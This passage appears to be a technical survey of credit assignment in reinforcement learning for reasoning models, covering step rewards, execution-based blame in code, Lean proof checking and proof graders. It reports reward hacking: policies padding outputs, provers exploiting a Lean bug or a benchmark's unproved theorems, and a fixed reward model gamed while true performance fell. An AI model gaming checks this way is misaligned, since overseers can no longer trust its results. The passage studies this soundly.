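In the primes example, counting 9 as a prime would earn 1, while the sound steps would earn 2. In a failed attempt, only the wrong steps would receive the extra penalty. A right answer always earns more than a wrong one, which proved important. When Xie and colleagues made the penalty for wrong steps too large, solutions grew longer and accuracy fell, because the policy filled them with simple, correct steps that didn't solve the problem.

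### A small model that learned more from step rewards

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, avoided learned scores altogether. GSM8K comes with worked solutions, so they compared the intermediate results in a model's solution with those in the reference. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They then trained a model with 0.5 billion weights using GRPO:

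| Weight on steps / on the final answer | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% / 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% / 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% / 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% / 100% | 53.8% |

A ten-point lead for process rewards is large but plausible for a weak model, which can get some intermediate results right even when its solution fails. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers call the differences indicative rather than statistically confirmed. The method also needs a worked solution for every problem and would penalize a valid approach with different intermediate results.

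The reasoning seems to have got worse. On a sample of 45 questions, the share of solutions that were logically well formed was 56% before training, 40% after training on final answers and 22% after training only on steps. The paper's abstract describes the steps as more valid, but its table contradicts this. The model trained on steps wrote much longer solutions, repeated itself and sometimes strayed from the problem before returning to the right calculation. It earned credit for matching a number in the reference, whether or not the argument around that number made sense.

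## Can running code show which step was at fault?

A process reward model can only predict which step is wrong. For a program, a run provides direct evidence. Besides the pass-or-fail result, it can show:

- the type of error, such as a division by zero
- the line where the program stopped
- which lines ran
- the value of each variable after each line
- which tests failed, and what the program returned for them

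Most of the information from running code shows where a fault became visible, which may be far from the fault itself. This limits its use for assigning credit to individual steps, although it has the advantage of not depending on a learned model's judgement.

### A wrong value on line 3 and a crash on line 9

Suppose the task is to return the average gap between neighbouring times in a list, and the model writes:

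```
1  def average_gap(times):
2      times = sorted(times)
3      count = len(times) - 2
4      total = 0
5      for i in range(1, len(times)):
6          earlier = times[i - 1]
7          later = times[i]
8          total = total + later - earlier
9      return total / count
```

Given the times 3 and 8, the correct answer is 5, but the program sets `count` to 0 on line 3 and stops on line 9 with a division by zero. Two times have one gap between them, so line 3 should subtract 1 instead of 2.

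| Rule for placing blame | Lines penalized |
|---|---|
| Penalize the whole program | All nine |
| Penalize only lines that ran | All nine |
| Penalize the line in the error message | Line 9 |
| Penalize the first difference from a correct run | Line 3 |

The error message points to the line that divides the total by the count. That line is correct, so penalizing it makes the model less likely to write a correct step. Comparing the variables' values with those from a correct run works better, because they agree until line 3, after which `count` should be 1. But this needs a correct program that takes similar steps. The single line `return (max(times) - min(times)) / (len(times) - 1)` is also a correct solution, and it has no `count` to compare.

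The evidence also depends on the test. Given 1, 4 and 9, the faulty program returns 8 instead of 4 without crashing, so there is no error message.

Even without a correct program, a tool can still trace a bad value back to where it came from. *Casper* (Cornu, Barr and colleagues, 2015) does this for Java programs that crash because a variable is null, meaning that it points to nothing. It replaces each null with an object that records its path through the program. Of 14 real bugs, Casper reconstructed the whole path for 13, and 11 of those paths included the place that the developers fixed. For 7 of the 14, the developers' fix was outside all the methods in the stack trace, the list of calls in progress at the time of the crash. Stack traces did better in a larger study cited by *Locating Crashing Faults based on Crash Stack Traces* (2014), where those in about 60% of bug reports contained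 a place that developers fixed.

### Penalties by type of error

RLTF, whose partial-credit rule appeared earlier, also uses error messages to penalize particular lines. Liu and colleagues sorted Python errors into three groups:

| Error | Extra penalty |
|---|---|
| Index out of range, undefined name, wrong type, missing package, division by zero, most syntax errors | The line in the error message |
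| Time limit exceeded, too many recursive calls, code cut off at the length limit | The whole program |
| Wrong indentation, unclosed triple quotes | None |

The extra penalty is −0.3. When it applies to a single line, it is scaled up so that the line receives as much in total as a whole program would. If line 9 of `average_gap` contains a ninth of the tokens, each of its tokens gets −2.7. The reasoning behind the first group is that fixing the line prevents the error from recurring. Checking for zero on line 9 would prevent this crash, but the answer would still be wrong.

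Such cases are probably common. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) found that out-of-bounds errors were the most frequent runtime errors in code written by language models. Programs often calculate an index on one line and use it on another.

On APPS, a 770-million-parameter model solved 1.37% of problems on the first attempt when trained with whole-program rewards, 1.41% when line penalties were added, and 1.45% when partial credit was added as well. The line penalties added about two solved problems out of 5,000. Their effect was clearer with 1,000 attempts per problem, where they raised the share solved from 18.3% to 19.3%. In a larger model, the full method made crashes and syntax errors rarer, but more programs ran and then failed a test. Liu and colleagues conclude that errors of meaning remain harder to fix.

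Logic errors that don't stop the program matter more as models improve. In Kumar and colleagues' training runs, only about 8% of attempts stopped with an error, while 35% ran normally but failed because of faulty logic.

### Lines that never ran

A line that never ran can't have affected the result. *StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a test input runs only 75% of a program. Its method excludes the tokens of unexecuted lines from the update.

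StepCoder also shortens the task. At first, the model receives most of a correct solution and writes only the end. Once it succeeds often enough, the starting point moves back to an earlier conditional statement, and eventually the model writes the whole program. Success is more frequent this way because the model has fewer decisions to get right. It is also easier to locate a fault, because the supplied part is correct and receives no update. If the model is given lines 1 to 8 of a correct `average_gap` and the program fails, the fault must be on line 9.

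Dou and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-weight model on a cleaned version of APPS:

| Training | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.7% |
| RLTF | 32.7% |
| PPO, updating only lines that ran | 34.6% |
| PPO with shorter completion tasks | 35.5% |
| StepCoder, with both changes | 36.1% |

Skipping unexecuted lines added 2.9 points on its own but only 0.6 when combined with the completion tasks, so much of its benefit overlaps with theirs. Kumar and colleagues point out that this rule can't distinguish between lines when the program runs all of them.

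### Comparing values with a correct run

Kumar and colleagues' own method is for programs that finish normally but fail a test. In one example, the program had to find the length of a list's longest strictly increasing subsequence. The model wrote `>=` instead of `>`, so the program counted equal numbers as an increase and returned 4 instead of 3 for the list 1, 3, 3, 5. It finished without an error, and the only line that didn't run was an early return for empty lists.

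The software runs this program and a reference solution on the first failing input and records the variables at about a dozen points. The first difference appears when the program compares the two 3s, so the software assigns the entire penalty to the code containing that comparison. If a program's structure differs too much from the reference solution's, the software spreads the penalty evenly.

| Where the penalty for faulty logic goes | HumanEval | MBPP |
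|---|---|---|
| First difference | 82.1% | 68.9% |
| Last difference | 80.2% | 67.5% |
| A random point that ran | 79.6% | 67.1% |
| Evenly over the program | 79.0% | 67.4% |

The first difference did best on both benchmarks, as expected if correct placement matters. But on HumanEval it beat uniform penalties by only five tasks.

Matching up the variables of two programs is difficult, so a helper language model reads both records and identifies the first difference. The results depend heavily on that model. Training with a helper of 7 billion weights gave the scores in the first row, but with a helper of 1.5 billion the policy reached only 78.9% and 66.1%, no better than with even penalties. Kumar and colleagues argue that the policy wasn't just learning the helper's programming skills, because it finished 8.2 points above the smaller helper on HumanEval. This is weak evidence, because the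 policy had already scored 78.6% before training.

### Scoring a line by completing the program

In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a process reward model to score each line of a program. They labelled its training data with a binary search like OmegaPRM's, running the tests on up to 20 completions at each point. If any completion passed, they counted the lines up to that point as correct.

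As in mathematics, such labels can miss a mistake that the policy sometimes repairs. In `average_gap`, the policy could compensate for the mistake on line 3 by dividing by `count + 1` on line 9. If it did so in 5% of completions, line 3 would have a 64% chance of being labeled correct. If line 3 were labeled correct, the search would place the error on a later line.

Dai and colleagues used the line scores as extra rewards and initialized PPO's critic from the process reward model. The policy could raise its total score by writing more lines, so they divided the rewards by the number of lines. They also gave comments a neutral label, because comments are easier to write than correct code and the policy could exploit them.

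| Training | Qwen2.5-7B on LiveCodeBench | Doubao-Lite on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 27.5% | 28.2% |
| Line rewards added | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Critic started from the process reward model | 29.6% | 28.2% |
| Both | 30.1% | 29.8% |

The gains came from responses longer than 100 tokens, as we would expect if the line scores help with credit assignment. They also depended on which labels the team used. Doubao-Lite scored 26.9% when the team trained the process reward model on all the labelled programs, which was worse than with test results alone. It scored 29.8% when they kept only the failed programs that had a repairable beginning.

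### Predicting values instead of writing code

Execution gives an exact label for every step if the task is to predict what an existing program does. In *StepCodeReasoner*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model insert print statements into programs, mostly after important assignments, after loops and before the final return. The policy reasons about the program and predicts each printed value before giving the final output. The Python interpreter supplies the true values, so each prediction gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.

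Training compares each prediction with the predictions other attempts made at the same point. It also adds a bonus of 0.3 for a correct value, rising to 0.6 if all the later values are correct too. The larger bonus doesn't require the later values to depend on this one, so it can reward a step that had no influence on them.

On a benchmark of short Python functions, where the policy had to predict the output, the results were:

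| Training | Correct intermediate values | Correct final outputs |
|---|---|---|
| CodeReasoner, an earlier method | 63.5% | 85.6% |
| Rewards for the final output only | 66.3% | 84.5% |
| StepCodeReasoner | 80.7% | 91.6% |

Models trained on final outputs often got the final output right despite mistakes in earlier steps, and step rewards corrected many of these mistakes. However, the gain depended on writing out the values during the test. Without the print statements, StepCodeReasoner's average on this benchmark, which also includes predicting inputs, fell from 91.1% to 84.8%, below CodeReasoner's 86.0%.

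The benefit for writing programs was small. StepCodeReasoner scored 90.1% on HumanEval and 19.4% on LiveCodeBench, up from 88.4% and 18.2% for the model it started from. An existing program has one correct value at each point, but a model writing a new program can choose among many sequences of steps, so the interpreter has no fixed value to compare each step with.

### Running tools during a mathematical solution

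Models can also run code partway through a mathematical solution, using a calculator for arithmetic, Python for longer computations, or symbolic algebra software to manipulate formulas exactly. An early method, PAL, had the model write a program, which Python then ran. A later method, ReTool, used outcome rewards to teach a model when and how to call such tools.

A successful call shows that a particular computation ran and, barring a bug in the tool, that it gave this output. It doesn't show that the problem called for that computation. If the model in the earlier primes example gives Python its faulty list, Python correctly adds the numbers and gets 77. Rewarding successful calls would then reinforce counting 9 as a prime. Symbolic algebra can sometimes show more, such as that two lines of a derivation are equivalent, but it can't show that the first line describes the problem.

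*Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (Liu and Xie, 2026) tests the parts of a solution separately. Each problem comes with a graph of smaller problems, and the model must write Python functions to solve many of them. Hidden tests check each function, and a hidden call checks whether the program's output matches the answer the model reports.

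Liu and Xie constructed a faulty solution to a problem in which $n$ is a whole number chosen at random from 1 to 2023! and the task is to find the probability that $n^n+50$ and $n+1$ have no common factor above 1. Since $n$ leaves a remainder of −1 when divided by $n+1$, we can replace $n^n+50$ with 51 if $n$ is even and 49 if $n$ is odd when checking for common factors. The faulty solution uses 49 in both cases. Its code runs, and the output matches its reported answer of 6/7, but the correct probability is 265/357, or about 0.74. Testing an even value such as $n=2$ exposes the mistake, because the original numbers are 54 and 3, which share a factor of 3, but the faulty function compares 49 with 3 and finds no common factor.

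The largest term in the reward is 1.5 for a correct final answer. A match between the program and the reported answer adds 0.75, and credit for running and passing the hidden tests is cut to a quarter of its value if the answer is wrong. With these weights, a correct answer in the required format earns at least 1.60 and a wrong one at most 1.45.

Each function also has its own reward, which combines its test results with a share of the reward for the answer. Training compares this reward with those for the same function in the other attempts. Suppose two of four attempts are correct and two use 49 for both cases. If we leave out the small terms for links between functions, the paper's formula gives:

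| Function | Reward in a correct attempt | Reward in a faulty attempt | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even $n$ | 3.03 | 0.65 | +1 and −1 |
| Odd $n$ | 3.03 | 0.96 | +1 and −1 |

The function for odd $n$ is correct in all four attempts, but in the faulty ones it gets the same penalty as the function that caused the error. It loses reward because the final answer is wrong, and dividing by the standard deviation then removes the difference between the two functions' penalties. The method assigns credit better when every attempt fails. If all four answers were wrong for some other reason and only two attempts had a faulty even function, the correct even functions would get +1, the faulty ones −1, and the odd functions 0.

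After imitation training, a 9-billion-weight model answered 43.25% of 400 test problems correctly. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.50%. The share that also passed every hidden test and format check rose from 32.25% to 52.25%, so about 15% of the final solutions had a correct answer but failed another check. Liu and Xie didn't compare their rewards with a plain answer check, so we don't know how much the function tests contributed. The model receives the graph with the problem, so it doesn't have to work out how to divide the problem into parts.

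### Faults with no single line to blame

Execution locates a fault well if the program fails on the faulty line, as with an undefined name or a missing package. With a similar reference solution, it can also locate a wrong operator or starting value. It is much less informative about the choice of algorithm. A program that compares every pair of items may work on short lists but exceed the time limit on long ones, and the interpreter then stops at whichever line is running. RLTF's penalty for the whole program is reasonable in this case, but it also falls on the code that reads the input and prints the result.

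A misread specification is even harder to locate. If the task had asked for the median gap, a corrected `average_gap` would fail even though every line did what the model intended. The first difference from a reference run might appear where the reference starts a list of gaps, but the mistake happened earlier, when the model interpreted the task. Reasoning models often write a long plan before the code, and an interpreter can't run that plan.

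Sometimes the fault is that the model left something out. If a program lacks a check for an empty list, for example, there is no faulty token to penalize. According to *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey of methods for finding bugs, 30% of the real faults in a database called Defects4J involved missing code, and 76% involved more than one line. Human developers made those mistakes, so the proportions may differ for language models.

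For this reason, *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces successes instead of failures. One model writes a browser game, and other models play it and judge whether each action worked. The functions that ran during successful actions get extra credit if the game as a whole scored above average, and a smaller penalty if it scored below. This raised the score on a set of small games from 70.3 to 75.3. Accuracy on ordinary web pages hardly changed, but training reached a similar reward in about half as many steps.

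If a behaviour depends on code in several places, the first suspicious fragment may be only part of the fault. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) therefore extends the blame to related code, such as the enclosing function and other places that use the same variables. This includes more of the faulty code but probably also blames more correct code.

Even a one-word mistake can be hard to locate from the output. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a database query in which only the selected column is wrong. Executing the query shows that the result is wrong, but the method uses the model's predictions to assign blame. It passes the query through the model twice, once with the checker's information and once without it, and places most of the penalty on the tokens whose predicted probabilities change most.

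## How can a mathematical proof be rewarded?

When a problem asks for a number, a checker can score the model's answer by comparing it with the correct one. A task such as "prove that there are infinitely many primes" already states its conclusion, so the reward has to come from judging the argument. Some developers have the model write its proof in a formal language that a program can check, and others train a second model to grade proofs written in ordinary language.

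### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A proof starts with one goal, the statement itself. Each step, called a tactic, either fails or replaces a goal with new goals that together imply it. Some tactics leave no new goals, and the proof is finished when no goals remain. Lean then passes the result to its kernel, a small program that checks every inference. People could in theory check a proof by hand, but *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) points out that a formal proof has too many steps.

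The kernel's verdict makes a natural outcome reward, 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else. Lean also accepts or rejects each tactic, which looks like the step-by-step signal that tests and answer checks lack. But a valid step need not make progress. This short proof shows that 2 + 2 equals 5 or 2 + 2 equals 4:

```
theorem one_side : 2 + 2 = 5 ∨ 2 + 2 = 4 := by
  have h : 3 = 3 := rfl
  right
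  rfl
```

The first tactic records a true but irrelevant fact. The second chooses to prove the right-hand side of the "or", and the third closes that goal by calculation. The prover could also have written `left`:

| Tactic | Accepted? | What remains to be proved |
|---|---|---|
| `have h : 3 = 3 := rfl` | Yes | The same statement |
| `right` | Yes | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| `rfl` after `right` | Yes | Nothing |
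| `left` | Yes | 2 + 2 = 5 |
| `rfl` after `left` | No | 2 + 2 = 5 |

Lean accepts `left` because proving either side would be enough, but no proof is possible after that step. The error message appears one step later, much as the crash in `average_gap` appeared on a correct line. If training rewarded every accepted tactic, it would reinforce `left` as much as `right`, and a policy could collect more reward by recording that 3 = 3 a hundred times.

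The same thing happens in real projects. *ProofVMM* (2026), which proposes a way to audit Lean proofs, describes a contribution with 21 auxiliary theorems that the kernel had accepted. None was on the path to the target theorem, which remained unproved.

Software can trace which earlier results a finished proof refers to, and that would exclude theorems like these 21. But it doesn't show which of the remaining results contributed to the conclusion. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, traced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and found that it depends on about 1.5 million definitions and theorems. Among them is a geometric condition that the code defines as always true. The proof creates a certificate for this condition and passes it along, but Schiller found no later step that takes the certificate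 apart to use it. A critic had argued that such empty steps make the whole proof worthless. Schiller correctly replies that they can't invalidate a conclusion that follows from the other steps. For credit assignment, this means that a valid step in a successful proof may have contributed little.

### AlphaProof and the number of steps left

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), gives every tactic a reward of −1, so the total reward for a proof is minus its length. Given the current goals, a neural network suggests tactics and predicts the remaining reward, which amounts to estimating how many steps are left. A search uses both outputs to choose which tactics to try next.

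In the example above, the shortest proof takes two steps, so a perfect estimate at the start would be −2. The tactic `right` has a reward of −1 and leaves a goal worth −1, so the total is still −2 and its advantage is 0. Recording that 3 = 3 also has a reward of −1 but leaves the estimate at −2, so the total is −3 and its advantage is −1. After `left` no proof exists, so the estimate should fall to the lowest value on the scale. The learned estimate can distinguish between these three steps, which Lean treats alike.

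Like critics and process reward models, it can be wrong. But here a wrong estimate mainly wastes search time, because the kernel still determines whether the proof is accepted.

Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals that all need proofs. AlphaProof then gives the original goal the value of its hardest subgoal. If one subgoal needs three more steps and another needs ten, the value is −10, not −13, which directs attention to the part most likely to block the proof.

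AlphaProof trained on roughly 80 million formal statements, which a language model translated from about a million informal problems. Many translations were inaccurate, and some of the resulting statements were false. These errors did less damage than wrong reference answers do elsewhere, because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, and a valid proof of a mistranslated statement is still a correct example of a proof.

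At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. To solve them, it also trained for days on many variants of each problem. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, treat this as evidence that a model can keep improving on its own attempts when the checker is sound.

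### Dividing a theorem into subgoals

AlphaProof searches tactic by tactic. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) instead trains a model to write whole proofs and uses subgoals to make success less rare. A large general-purpose model first plans the proof in words and writes a skeleton in Lean. Each subgoal in the skeleton ends in `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a proof. A smaller model with 7 billion weights then tries to replace each placeholder with a proof.

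Suppose a theorem has four subgoals and the model proves each one in 30% of attempts. If it has to prove all four at once, it succeeds about once in 123 attempts. If it can work on them separately, it needs about 13 shorter attempts in total. The completed proofs and the plans behind them become examples for the model to imitate, and the subgoals also serve as easier training problems.

The reinforcement learning that follows uses GRPO with groups of 32 attempts and a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof. Early in training, an extra reward encourages the model to keep the planned subgoals in its final proof. Credit is otherwise uniform within an attempt, so if an attempt proves three subgoals but fails on a fourth, training lowers the probability of the three correct proofs too. At a success rate of 0.8%, about 77% of the groups would also give no gradient, because all 32 attempts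 would fail.

Lean can accept a faulty skeleton at first, because `sorry` stands in for any proof. A skeleton that relies on 2 + 2 = 5 will pass until someone tries to fill the gap. So the division into subgoals has the same weakness as `left`, and only repeated failure on a subgoal suggests that the skeleton was bad.

The largest version proved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of mostly competition-level problems, when allowed 8,192 attempts at each. On PutnamBench, which contains much harder undergraduate competition problems, it proved just under 50 of 658. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) also used a pass-or-fail reward, but had the model state and prove lemmas before the main theorem so that it could reuse the proven ones in later attempts. It proved more than half of PutnamBench and, together with a geometry system, five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. These systems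 differ in size, search and training data, so comparing their results doesn't show how much the lemmas helped.

### Loopholes in the checking software

Reddy and Karmakar's claim that a proof checker can't be flattered is true of a correct kernel, but the software around the kernel can have bugs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that a bug in older versions of Lean let the `apply?` tactic report success for a theorem that had not passed the kernel. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. The paper concludes that a prover trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises its reward.

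Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, is less alarmed and reports seeing no AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless asked to. The two views are compatible, because training can reinforce exploiting a bug that the policy found by chance, as it did with the trigger phrases described earlier.

Problem files can contain loopholes too. When a benchmark states a problem as a theorem ending in `sorry`, later code can cite that theorem, so a prover could "prove" the problem by citing the benchmark's own unproved copy. An axiom in the file has the same effect. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend rejecting such files and applying the strictest available check during both training and final evaluation.

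Kernel bugs became a practical concern in 2026, when AI agents proved very good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the response, which was to ship Lean with four additional kernels. A bug now lets a false proof through only if every kernel has it. One of the new kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that everything it accepts is consistent, provided the underlying set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and that proof under Breitner's supervision. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds on eight threads, so checking a single proof with a second kernel should usually be fast enough to do during training.

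### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel only certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to check that this statement means the same thing as the original problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. A natural translation into Lean lets the variables be any natural number, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so $0^3+0^3=0^3$ is a solution and the formal statement is false.

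A reader who knows Lean can find that mistake in two lines, but the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has also proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and he considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that the statement is right.

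Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited 13 released versions of five benchmarks, containing about 10,300 problems. Their programs flagged 4,833 possible faults, of which 398 came with a machine-checked certificate, such as a counterexample. Neither number is an error rate, because several versions contain copies of the same problems and many of the other flags are warnings about code that may be fine. Half of the certified faults were uses of an axiom or a placeholder in a single benchmark, ProverBench.

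| Fault | Example | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory assumptions | A problem about the shortest period of a sequence, with a definition under which every length was a period | Too high, since anything follows from a contradiction |
| Missing part | A problem asks when two sides are equal, but the formal version asks only for the inequality | Too high |
| Error in the source | Two variables swapped in the general solution of an equation | Too low, since nobody can prove it |
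| Lean's conventions | Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, and 2 divided by 0 as 0 | Either way |

Correcting 20 problems with certified faults raised the number solved by DeepSeek-Prover-V2's smaller model from none to three, and by another prover from none to two. Repairing ProofNet statements that were too weak lowered the pass rates. These two effects can partly cancel, so an average pass rate can look accurate even when many problems are faulty.

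In training, an unprovable statement wastes attempts, like a coding task with broken tests. A statement with contradictory assumptions is worse because the policy is rewarded for finding the contradiction. If such statements are common, the policy could learn to look for contradictions first. In a similar case, an AI system called Aristotle solved problem 124 on Paul Erdős's list of open problems by proving a formal version that was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the trivial proof appeared.

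Language models can help to find mismatches, but they raise many false alarms. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known faults in Ammanamanchi and colleagues' test set, but only 24% of the faults it reported were real. Trying to prove a result that should be out of reach can be more informative. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes a test in which an agent spent several hours trying to derive a result the researchers believed was out of reach, or to refute one of the published theorems they had assumed. The agent found that one published theorem was wrong, although the Lean version matched it, and that one Lean statement didn't match its source. The researchers then proved the assumed theorems in Lean one after another, which ruled out false theorems but not Lean statements that differ from their sources.

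The gap also limits the use of Lean as a reward for ordinary answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a pipeline that translates a model's answer into Lean and then tries to prove it. Its precision was 84.5%, so about one accepted answer in six was wrong.

### Training a model to grade proofs

Most mathematicians write proofs in prose, and Lean lacks the definitions needed to state problems in many areas of mathematics. The alternative is a grader that reads the whole argument and, unlike a scorer of single steps, can detect a missing case. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained three models: a prover, a grader and a second grader that checks the first one's criticisms.

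The developers collected about 17,500 proof problems from competitions and had experts score a sample of model-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and one with a fatal error 0. The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. Its reward is

$$1-|s'-s|$$

where $s'$ is its score and $s$ is the expert's. A grader that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 therefore earns 0.5.

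Just as a model can reach a right answer by wrong reasoning, the grader can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while pointing to a fault that isn't there. The developers trained the second grader to judge whether each reported fault exists and justifies the score, again starting from experts' labels. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, the second grader measured that quality, so part of the gain could reflect criticisms tailored to its ratings rather than better criticisms.

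The prover then learns from the first grader's scores. After each proof it also has to grade its own work, and its reward is

$$0.76\times(\text{score of the proof})+0.24\times(\text{quality of the self-assessment})$$

The second term is high when the prover's grade agrees with the grader's and the faults it lists are real. If the listed faults always pass the second check, the formula gives:

| Score from the grader | Prover's own grade | Reward |
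|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A correct proof gets the highest reward, but a prover that reports its proof is wrong gets a higher reward than one that claims a wrong proof is correct. This rule also helps when every proof in a GRPO group is wrong. Some attempts will probably report the failure and others won't, so their rewards differ and the group produces a gradient. That gradient mainly teaches the model to assess its own proofs honestly, which is useful because the model can then revise a proof until it finds no more faults.

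The grader's comments may identify the exact line that is wrong, but the reward reduces them to one number for the entire response, which loses the error's location. DeepSeekMath-V2 therefore improves the grading of proofs much more than it improves credit assignment among their steps.

As the prover improved, people could no longer label its hardest proofs fast enough. The developers had the grader read each proof many times and had the second grader check any fault it found. A proof with enough confirmed faults got the lowest score those faults supported, and a proof with no confirmed faults got a 1. These scores replaced human labels in the last two rounds of training. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, although it wrote and revised many proofs per problem to do so.

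More recent evidence gives reasons to be careful with this kind of automatic labelling. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a grader without reference solutions caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. It also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Reading a proof many times may also help less than it seems to, since nine leading models used as judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes. These results concern other tasks and graders, so they don't show that DeepSeekMath-V2's labels were bad.

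Retraining the grader during the run, as DeepSeek did, probably matters. Reddy and Karmakar tested the idea on programs, where execution gives the true verdict. With a fixed reward model, GRPO raised the score from the reward model while the reward from execution fell by 90%. When they refitted the reward model on true verdicts for a tenth of the data, the reward from execution ended six times as high as with the fixed one. True verdicts are harder to get for prose proofs, because they have to come from an expert or from a translation into Lean, which may not match the original.

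### What AI has proved by late 2026

These methods were published while AI systems were still solving competition problems. In the autumn of 2026 such systems solved some of the best-known problems in mathematics:

| Result | System | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, a new formalization of a known proof (September) | Internal Anthropic model | Yes, 13 million lines |
| Navier–Stokes problem: smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time (September) | Internal OpenAI system | Yes |
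| Hundreds of results on open problems (October) | Internal OpenAI model | Some Lean code for about 45% of 722 papers |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, with Claude | Yes, 17 million lines |

The first of these completed a well-known list of 100 theorems to formalize, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result in November.

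The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has had the most thorough check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the statement is the one experts had already vetted in Mathlib, that the code compiles and proves this exact statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. On the day of the release, Sutherland (2026) published a table in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* showing that Lean's kernel replayed all 175,187 files without a rejection.

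OpenAI's October results vary more. According to Xena's November post, of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. For one paper on a conjecture open since 1960, the code proves a corollary. A sign error has led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

The developers have published much less about how they trained the models. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, statistics on the problems attempted, and the average compute per result, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It doesn't mention rewards. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most results came from one prompt to one agent. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann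 Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes press coverage reporting that Alpöge released Lean code without a conventional paper, after months of expert-guided work with Claude. That material explains neither the proof nor Claude's training.

According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to solve the problem, and another model then spent 17 hours on the Lean version. So Lean confirmed an argument that the agents had already found, whereas AlphaProof used Lean at every step of its search. The agents' training could still have relied on Lean, on graders like DeepSeek's, on final answers or on a mixture. The results show that current models can produce very long correct proofs, but they provide almost no evidence about which reward the models were trained with.

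## What changes when a coding task takes hundreds of actions?

A coding agent works in turns. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and a command, and the software runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads next. Given a bug report, an agent might search the project for an error message, open three files, write a script that reproduces the bug, edit a line, run the tests, undo the edit and try another. The average run mentioned earlier has 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or about 2,000 tokens per turn. Zhang's survey of credit assignment puts bug-fixing runs at 20 to more than 100 turns, compared with 5 to 20 for simpler agent tasks such as online shopping.

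GRPO still gives every action in a run the same advantage, so the noise from undeserved credit and blame grows with the number of turns. Zhang cites RAGEN, a study in which agents trained with one reward per run gradually began repeating the same safe actions.

### Actions with no right answer

A line of algebra is right or wrong as soon as the model writes it, but the value of a search depends on what it finds. Even opening the wrong file can help by ruling out a cause. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must leave a web page to log in before it can post a comment there. Leaving the page looks like a move away from the goal.

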